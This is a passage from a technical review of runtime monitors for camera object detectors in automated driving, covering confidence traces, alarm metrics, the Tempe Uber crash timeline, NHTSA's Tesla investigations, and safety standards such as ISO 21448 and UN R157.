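A monitor that guessed at random would catch 5%, so the one that relied on the detector's output was barely useful. However, its figures are suspect because the same four results, identical to three decimal places, appear for both Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, with two of them swapped. A copying mistake seems more likely than two different detectors producing the same results.

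The results for the main monitor also don't fit together perfectly. In one of the Faster R-CNN tests, it caught 88% of the bad windows at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 95% at 6.4%. These two points imply an AUROC (the catch rate averaged over all possible false-alarm rates) of at least 0.90, but the published value is 0.87. Neither oddity is large enough to reverse the finding, but an independent repeat would be welcome.

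A false-alarm rate of 5% is far too high for a warning in a car. If nearly all windows are good and the monitor evaluates a new one after every frame, it wrongly flags about 5,400 windows an hour. Evaluating one window every ten frames would still produce about 540 false flags an hour. Many of these would be adjacent and merge into longer alarms, but a driver would soon switch the system off. The researchers also removed objects under 25 pixels wide or high, which excludes the distant cars whose traces are the most ragged.

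### The mean score as an alarm

A simple alarm averages the confidence scores in a frame and sounds when the average falls below a threshold, as Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021) suggest in *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*. When they added blur and noise to driving images, the mean score of a YOLOv3 detector fell from 0.953 to 0.858, while its error rate rose from 14% to 27%. However, they averaged over whole sets of images and did not test an alarm on single frames.

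Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub ran that test in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*. They used the mean of each frame's scores above 0.5 as a possible warning sign and compared it with a monitor that reads internal values. The table gives the AUROC for detecting frames with low mAP. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two values in each cell are for a smaller and a larger version of Faster R-CNN.

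| Trained on | Tested on | Mean score | Internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.32, 0.36 | 0.90, 0.85 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.82, 0.80 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.51, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.59 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.62, 0.71 | 0.86, 0.83 |

In the first row, the mean score performs worse than guessing. The researchers intended a low mean as a warning, so this implies that the detector's bad frames tended to have higher means than its good ones. Missed objects may explain this. If a detector scores three cars at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, the mean is 0.80. If it then misses the two lower-scoring cars, the mean rises to 0.95.

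This is strong evidence against averaging the scores of whatever the detector reports, but much weaker evidence against confidence traces, because the test didn't follow any object from one frame to the next. For BDD100K, it used only one frame from each video. If each car had its own trace, the two lost cars would appear as two gaps.

Reading internal values isn't reliable everywhere either. In the third row, the larger detector's monitor has an AUROC of 0.59, hardly better than the mean score's 0.57. The researchers report that this monitor caught 81% of the bad frames, but they don't give the corresponding number of false alarms, which was probably large with an AUROC that low. A monitor trained on one dataset may pick up signs of trouble that don't carry over to another, just as calibration corrections often don't.

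### Checking against a tracker or a second camera

Another way to find a missed car is to check the detector's boxes against other evidence. In *Failing to Learn* (2017), Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues use a tracker that follows the same patch of the image from frame to frame, and a second camera mounted beside the first. Software can use the known distance between the two cameras to work out where a car in the right-hand image should appear in the left-hand one.

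In both cases, a predicted box with no matching detection suggests that the detector missed an object. The prediction may also be wrong, since trackers drift and a car visible to one camera can be hidden from the other. A classifier therefore decides whether each case is a real miss, using about a dozen features, such as the position and size of the predicted box and the number, overlap and confidence scores of the boxes around it. A detection counts only if its confidence score passes a threshold, which was 0.5 for two of the detectors but 0.98 for Faster R-CNN because it made so many confident false positives.

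The researchers trained everything on images from a video game and tested it on real recordings from KITTI. They graded the flagged misses by average precision, ranking the flags instead of the detector's boxes:

| Detector | Tracker, all mismatches | Tracker, with classifier | Second camera, all mismatches | Second camera, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
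| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

These are good results, given how demanding it is to go from a video game to real streets. They also show that mismatches alone are a better clue when the detector is better, probably because a good detector produces fewer stray boxes for the tracker to follow. The classifier matters most for the two weaker detectors.

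The tracker and the second camera mostly found different misses. For RRC, the most accurate of the three detectors, the tracker produced 1,335 flags and the second camera 1,509, but they shared only 493, so it is worth using both. The second camera also needs no earlier frames. If the left-hand detector misses a pedestrian who has just stepped out and the right-hand one doesn't, the mismatch shows in the first frame. Calculating the features and classifying them took 5 milliseconds per frame.

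The average precision covers only the mismatches. If the detector never finds a car in any earlier frame or in the other camera, there is no mismatch to grade, and the miss doesn't count against the method. Ramanagopal and colleagues say they can't find such objects. The two cameras also view the same scene from nearly the same place and use the same detector, so fog or glare that causes a miss in one image will often cause it in the other.

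### Weather instead of scores

Salvi and colleagues propose a monitor that uses the weather, the type of road, the time of day and image measurements such as brightness, contrast and blur to predict whether the detector is likely to miss something. It doesn't use the confidence score or any other part of the detector's output.

The monitor groups similar conditions and attaches an if-then rule to each group. The groups are fuzzy, meaning that an image can belong to a group only partly. Trained on about 6,100 images from BDD100K with the detector YOLOv5, the monitor formed ten groups and marked two as unreliable. The typical case in one is a dark city street on a clear night, and in the other a city street on an overcast day. Unlike a network that outputs only a number, the monitor gives people rules they can read and use to decide where the vehicle may drive.

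As an alarm, it hardly worked. Salvi and colleagues removed the conditions that the rules had marked as unreliable and tested several monitors on the remaining images, about 2,300 of them. The task was to flag images in which the detector missed a car in the danger zone ahead. All figures are shares of the images:

| Monitor | Dangerous misses flagged | Dangerous misses not flagged | Unnecessary alarms |
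|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The fuzzy rules flagged none of the about 11 dangerous misses. The neural network caught most of them, but only by raising an alarm for more than three-quarters of the images. The table's first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor, because the detector missed the same cars each time, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%.

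These figures don't support the abstract's claim that the monitor increases safety more than others do. Salvi and colleagues argue that little was left to gain once they had excluded the bad conditions. But when they counted every missed object, dangerous or not, their monitor flagged errors in 1.8% of the images and missed them in 40%, so many errors were left to find. A more likely reason is that weather and lighting stay the same for minutes, while a detector can lose a car from one frame to the next. Weather and lighting can therefore indicate when a vehicle should be more careful in general, but not the frame in which the detector lost the car ahead.

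### The same gap under each method

Suppose the detector scores a car at 0.9 up to frame 9, misses it completely from frame 10 to frame 19, and finds it again at 0.9 in frame 20. The tracker keeps its identity throughout. The methods would respond as follows:

| Method | Use of the confidence score | Response to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker check | only through the detection threshold | alarm in frame 20, if T is long enough |
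| Backward logic rule | directly, against two limits | alarm in frame 20 |
| Forward logic rule | directly, against two limits | alarm in frame 10 |
| PTC-IoU | directly, as a weight | low in frames 10 and 20, recovers in between |
| Prediction from internal values | none | alarm only if mAP over ten frames falls below 0.4 |
| Comparison with a tracker | threshold and features | possible alarm from frame 10 |
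| Fuzzy rules | none | no response |

Two of these methods respond only after the danger has passed. The forward rule and the comparison with a tracker respond immediately, but both would also respond if the detected car had simply driven behind a lorry. The classifier in *Failing to Learn* is designed to distinguish such cases, but the logic rule has no equivalent. A sensible design might use the forward rule to raise a provisional alarm and a second camera or another sensor to confirm it, instead of waiting half a second for more bad frames.

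None of these studies reports the two numbers that matter most in a car, the false alarms per hour of driving and the delay before a correct alarm, so how well these methods would work there is hard to judge. Measuring both takes long stretches of continuous video, including many uneventful hours. A monitor that raises no false alarms in three hours could still average about one an hour, and ruling out a rate above one per hundred hours would take about 300 hours without a false alarm.

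## What a trace can and cannot say about road safety

Safety depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses the detector's output. If the detector loses a car for half a second, that car may never be in danger, because other software can keep track of it. A steady trace also doesn't prove that the vehicle will brake.

### Failures that leave no mark

Without labels, a trace begins with the first detection. An object that the detector never finds has no trace, so no one can tell from the recorded scores that it was there.

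This can happen often, even with recent software. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a YOLO detector to find roadworks and read temporary speed limits. In 35 minutes of driving, its speed-limit readings had a precision of 95.45% and a recall of 53.85%. The paper reports one false positive, so these figures fit 21 correct readings and 18 missed signs. Before it reports a limit from an ordinary sign, the system has to follow the sign for at least 15 frames, which takes one second at its usual frame rate, and get the same reading in at least 80% of them. Some of the missed signs may therefore have had short traces inside the system, but a driver would have received no speed limit from them.

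A detector can also give a wrong answer a high score in every frame, as the checks on traffic-camera video showed. Software that steadies the output can make such an error last longer. The traffic-sign system in *Beyond Benchmarks* stores the last five classifications of each sign and picks the most common label. Once that label is frequent and confident enough, the system locks it and changes it only on strong contrary evidence. This raised classification accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over frame-by-frame output. But if a 60 sign looks like an 80 in the first few frames, the system can lock in the wrong limit, without the flicker that could reveal the error.

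Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues found 21 correct speed readings and no wrong ones. With so few readings, the true error rate could still be as high as about 13%.

Even a perfect box can come with the wrong distance. One simple way to estimate distance from a single camera is to compare the height of the box with an assumed height for the car:

distance = assumed height × focal length in pixels / height of the box

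A confidence trace doesn't show errors in estimated distance. For example, a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree horizontal view has a focal length of about 1,663 pixels, so a sports car 1.2 m high fills about 50 pixels of image height at 40 m. Software that estimates distance from that height and assumes the car is 1.5 m high would place it at 50 m, 10 m too far away. The detector could still score the car at 0.95 in every frame with an IoU of 1. Real systems often use better methods to estimate distance, but their errors don't appear in a confidence trace either.

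Other sensors can expose some of these failures. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) would both give a distance different from the estimated 50 m. A map can help reveal missed permanent signs. The maps in Uber's automated test vehicles included traffic signs and signals, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Software with such a map could start a blank trace for every stop sign on the route before the camera reaches it, so a sign that the detector never found would appear as one long gap.

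A map can't help with anything that arrived after it was made. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues point out that maps often lack temporary speed limits, and no map can list a pedestrian or a broken-down car. Only another sensor can reveal those, and it may miss them too. Adding more camera detectors helps less, since they often miss the same objects.

### How software bridges a gap

Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position and motion, predicts where it will be in the next frame, and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving platforms, use Kalman filters, according to Chai, Lu and Velipasalar in *Weighted Average Precision*. A tracker that drops a car only after nine consecutive misses would keep tracking it even if the detector missed it in every other frame.

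They study adversarial examples, which are images altered to deceive a neural network. They count an attack as effective only if it succeeds in every frame of a run long enough to defeat the tracker, but they also cite an attack that fools a tracking system in three consecutive frames. Even a short gap can therefore be harmful when someone causes it deliberately.

ByteTrack can bridge some gaps in a trace by using the detector's low-scoring boxes, which most trackers throw away. It first matches high-scoring boxes to the objects it is already tracking, then compares the unmatched objects with the low-scoring boxes. Suppose a car scores 0.85, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.80 in four frames. At a threshold of 0.5, its trace has a two-frame gap. ByteTrack can use the two low-scoring boxes to follow the car through the gap if they match the car's predicted position. If the detector had reported no boxes in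 those frames, ByteTrack would have had to rely on prediction alone. A trace shows the difference between these cases only if it keeps low scores instead of replacing them with blanks.

Two thresholds can also prevent flicker. The roadworks system gives each frame an overall score for how much it looks like a work zone, then smooths it:

smoothed score = 0.3 × new score + 0.7 × previous smoothed score

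It switches on at 0.70 and off at 0.45. This score describes a scene, not one object, but the method works the same way on a confidence trace. Here is an invented example:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Smoothed score | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Raw score, one threshold of 0.70 | on | off | on | off | on |
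| Smoothed score, one threshold of 0.70 | on | on | on | off | on |
| Smoothed score, two thresholds | on | on | on | on | on |

Smoothing the score delays the system's response. If the smoothed score starts at zero and every new frame scores 0.90, it takes five frames to pass 0.70. At 15 frames a second, that is a third of a second, in which a car at 48 km/h travels 4.4 m. The system can also be slow to switch off. If the raw score settles at 0.50 after the work zone ends, the smoothed score never falls below 0.45.

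In early tests, the complete system produced 2.6 false positives an hour, 84.6% fewer than the detector alone. It also uses a second network to check the scene, so the reduction can't be attributed to smoothing alone. On 490 labelled video sequences, it found 96.5% of the work zones, and 68.7% of its reports were correct. A report counted as correct if it overlapped a real work zone at any point, however late. The system placed only 43% of the transitions, such as entering or leaving a zone, within 30 frames of the right moment. That delay might be tolerable for a speed warning, but not for detecting a pedestrian.

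A gap limit set in frames is hard to interpret without the frame rate. The *Albireo* framework fills gaps of up to two frames and was tested on video with five frames a second. At that rate, two missing frames leave 0.6 seconds between real detections, during which a vehicle at 48 km/h travels 8 m. At 30 frames a second, the same gap leaves 0.1 seconds, and the vehicle travels 1.3 m.

When the detector misses an object, Albireo predicts its box and reuses the detector's last score for it. If the detector scores a car at 0.86, misses it for two frames and then scores it at 0.90, Albireo outputs 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.90. A trace of Albireo's output hides the gap, while a trace of the detector's raw scores suggests that the vehicle lost track of the car when it didn't. Judging safety requires both traces, with the scores of predicted boxes marked.

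To save energy, Albireo doesn't run the detector on every frame, and with YOLO26x it skipped 19.3% of them. A blank in the raw scores may therefore mean only that the detector was off. Bridging fills these gaps by predicting an object's position from earlier ones, so it can't help with an object that has just appeared. A pedestrian who steps out during a skipped frame can't be detected until the detector runs again. Albireo's developers make no safety-critical guarantees.

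### From missed frames to a crash

The danger of a gap depends on its length and on where the object is. In the stopped-car scenario from Salvi and colleagues, a crash follows 14 consecutive misses.

Their crash-rate calculation doesn't use those 14 frames, though. They take a miss rate of about 23%, assume the vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 m, and count every miss as a crash. At 40 km/h, the vehicle would meet 80 stopped cars an hour and hit about 18 of them. The assumption is deliberately cautious, but the result is so pessimistic that we can learn little about the vehicle from it.

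The chance that the detector misses all of the last 14 frames before a crash depends heavily on how the misses cluster. In the table below, the detector misses 23% of frames in every case, and only the chance that one missed frame is followed by another changes. The calculation assumes that a single detection in those 14 frames would be enough to avoid the crash.

| Chance that the next frame is missed too | Chance of missing all 14 frames | One crash every |
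|---|---|---|
| 23% (independent misses) | 1 in 900 million | 11 million hours |
| 50% | 1 in 36,000 | 450 hours |
| 80% | 1.3% | 1 hour |
| 95% | 12% | 6 minutes |

The detector's recall is 77% in every row, whether crashes are rare or happen every few minutes. A trace can distinguish these cases because it shows how often misses occur consecutively. This may be the best argument for recording traces in safety work.

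The 23% looks too high for a car directly ahead. When the researchers tested their monitors, the detector made a dangerous miss in only about 0.5% of the images. Using 0.5% instead would make the crashes in the last three rows about 46 times rarer, but the relative differences between those rows would stay the same.

Average precision (AP) also does not account for where a missed object is or how it is moving. *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2023) weights each object by its distance, how close it would come if both vehicles kept their present speed and direction, and how long that would take. For example, a detector on a vehicle driving at 15 m/s might miss two cars. One is stopped 60 m ahead in the same lane, four seconds from a collision. The other is 10 m away in the next lane, but it is pulling ahead and will never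 come closer. Missing the first is far more serious, but AP counts both the same.

They applied their weights to nine detectors on the nuScenes driving dataset. In several settings, the detector that ranked best by the usual measure was no longer the best choice. A report on traces would likewise be much more informative if it gave the number of seconds left before a collision alongside a half-second gap. The weights assume constant speed and direction, however, so they can be too low for a cyclist who is about to swerve.

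### Radar, lidar and networks without boxes

Many vehicles combine the camera's detections with data from radar or lidar, a process called sensor fusion. If the camera loses a car for a second but the radar keeps tracking it, the gap in the camera's trace may have no effect on the driving. But heavy rain can affect several sensors at once.

Radar has difficulty with stationary objects because it also receives echoes from bridges, signs and barriers, and software that braked for all of them would be unusable. A vehicle might therefore need its camera to confirm a stopped car before braking hard. In that case, a gap in the camera's trace matters even when the radar has detected the car.

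Regulators also investigate unnecessary braking. NHTSA examined complaints that Teslas slowed suddenly at higher speeds with no obstacle ahead in the lane, then closed the investigation, citing a low demonstrated hazard. A trace built from labelled objects would not record these events or other false alarms.

Some driving software has no separate object detector. An end-to-end driving network takes camera images and directly produces a planned path or steering and speed commands. It may never output a box or a confidence score for the car ahead, so there may be no data for a confidence trace.

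If the network also outputs boxes, for training or for the driver's display, engineers can still trace them over time. But the planned path might not depend on those boxes, so a gap in them doesn't prove that the plan didn't account for a car. Plotting the planned speed frame by frame would be more direct. If the plan alternates between braking and accelerating as the vehicle approaches a stopped car, something is wrong, whether or not any box flickers. Engineers can also run a public detector on the same video, but this only tests the public detector.

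### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had 11 cameras, eight radars and a lidar on the roof. They detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system tracked her until the end. The NTSB reconstructed how the system classified her and where it expected her to go:

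| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
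| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the SUV's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated a woman who had been crossing the road for several seconds as a new object that had not moved yet. The system also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated it as stationary.

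Sensor fusion contributed to the problem. The radar had estimated the pedestrian's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the system treated her as a new object and could not determine her speed. Separate traces for the radar and the lidar might have shown no fault at that moment, because the system lost her tracking history between the two sensors.

A steadier label might not have been enough. When the classification briefly stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle", the system wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or cyclist would. A longer history of her positions would probably have shown that she was moving sideways, but the software never had one.

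The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The vehicle had time to stop. It was travelling at about 20 m/s, and its software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, which gives a stopping distance of about 42 m. A correct prediction at least about 2.1 seconds before the impact would have been early enough if braking had started at once.

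The table records class labels, mostly from the lidar, and the NTSB's timeline gives no confidence scores. Still, the table shows how much a confidence trace depends on the way it is built. A trace for the class "pedestrian" would probably have been blank throughout, while a trace of whichever class scored highest might have looked normal.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes. Uber also let the system brake as hard as its limits permit when it can no longer avoid a collision. Keeping the history would make the same unstable labels much less harmful, even with the same sensors and classifier.

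### Teslas and emergency vehicles

NHTSA opened an investigation into the Autopilot crashes with stationary emergency vehicles in August 2021 and upgraded it in June 2022. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 crashes that took place between January 2018 and January 2022. Some involved trucks that protect road crews rather than police cars or fire engines.

The vehicles detected at least some of the obstacles. In most of the 16 crashes, the forward collision warning sounded immediately before the impact, and in about half of them automatic emergency braking intervened. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before the impact. Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the impact, on average.

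This pattern fits late recognition, but it doesn't show why recognition was late. In the PaniCar experiments, scores oscillated at about 1.3 Hz, which would be around ten cycles in eight seconds. A detector flickering like that should have recovered several times during the approach, unless distance or glare hid the car throughout. For flicker to cause such a crash, the rest of the software would have had to disregard these intermittent detections. That is possible, and the PaniCar tracker test didn't settle it. The warning and braking features may also have used other sensors or different rules from Autopilot's steering and speed control.

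NHTSA looked into detection when it asked Tesla in October 2021 about software updates intended to improve the recognition of emergency lights in the dark, but its conclusions were about drivers. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially said to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could measure this, and for more than ten seconds in 19.

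In 82% of the cases where NHTSA could check, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. The agency found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive for a system that needs constant supervision. It gives obstacle detection and path planning as examples of abilities that a situation might exceed, but doesn't say which one failed in any particular crash. No public evidence links these crashes to fluctuating confidence scores.

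Tesla recalled the affected vehicles in December 2023, and NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. On the same day, NHTSA opened a separate query into whether the remedy was adequate. At least 20 cars had crashed after receiving it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, had received the software remedy by 28 January 2026. That figure does not measure how well the remedy works.

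A different Tesla investigation is more relevant to runtime monitors because it covers the carmaker's own system for detecting poor perception. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. NHTSA (2026) says it will examine how well Tesla's updated software detects degraded camera visibility and how it warns the driver. It will also analyse six recent incidents that may be related. The NHTSA document does not mention confidence scores.

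NHTSA also gave driverless vehicle developers until the end of July 2026 to present solutions for vehicles that enter emergency scenes or block ambulances (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*).

### What standards and regulations ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not capable enough. A typical example is a detector that misses a car in glare even though no part has broken. Developers who follow the standard look for the conditions that trigger such failures, test the system under them, and keep watching for new ones after the vehicle goes on sale.

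Confidence traces are well suited to finding triggering conditions. Comparing traces with the lights off and on, for example, could identify one. The developer still has to show what the complete vehicle does, since a drop in one detector's score is not in itself a hazard.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers the data, testing and safety arguments for AI components, and measures during operation. A trace could serve as evidence in a safety argument, for instance by showing that gaps longer than half a second are rare within 60 m. It would not be enough on its own, because some objects never get a trace. Neither document limits how much a confidence score may fluctuate.

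In countries that have adopted it, UN Regulation No. 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to cope with conditions that shorten their detection range, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. Traces sorted by distance could help engineers detect when the range has shrunk. A live monitor would also need a reliable alarm threshold, which is harder to establish.

The same regulation requires a data recorder that logs the time of events such as switching the system on or off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and severe failures. It does not require a list of confidence scores, and such a list would not meet the recorder requirement. Ordinary event data recorders store data such as speed and braking in the seconds before a crash, which can show that a vehicle didn't slow down but not whether its detector had found the obstacle.

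In the United States, NHTSA has required manufacturers since 2021 to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. The reports vary widely in detail. For the 510 crashes it reviewed from August 2022 onwards, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had videos and data logs for only some of them. Tesla also largely received crash data only when an airbag or a similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes in the US, so a recorder that saved traces only when an airbag deployed would miss most crashes.

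Confidence traces take up little storage. With 20 objects in view, 30 frames a second and 20 bytes for each score and its labels, a vehicle would produce 12 kilobytes a second. A record of the 30 seconds before a crash would take up 360 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Investigators would also need each object's class, the tracker's status, any radar or lidar match, and the time at which the software decided to brake. With that information, they could tell which part of the system had failed.
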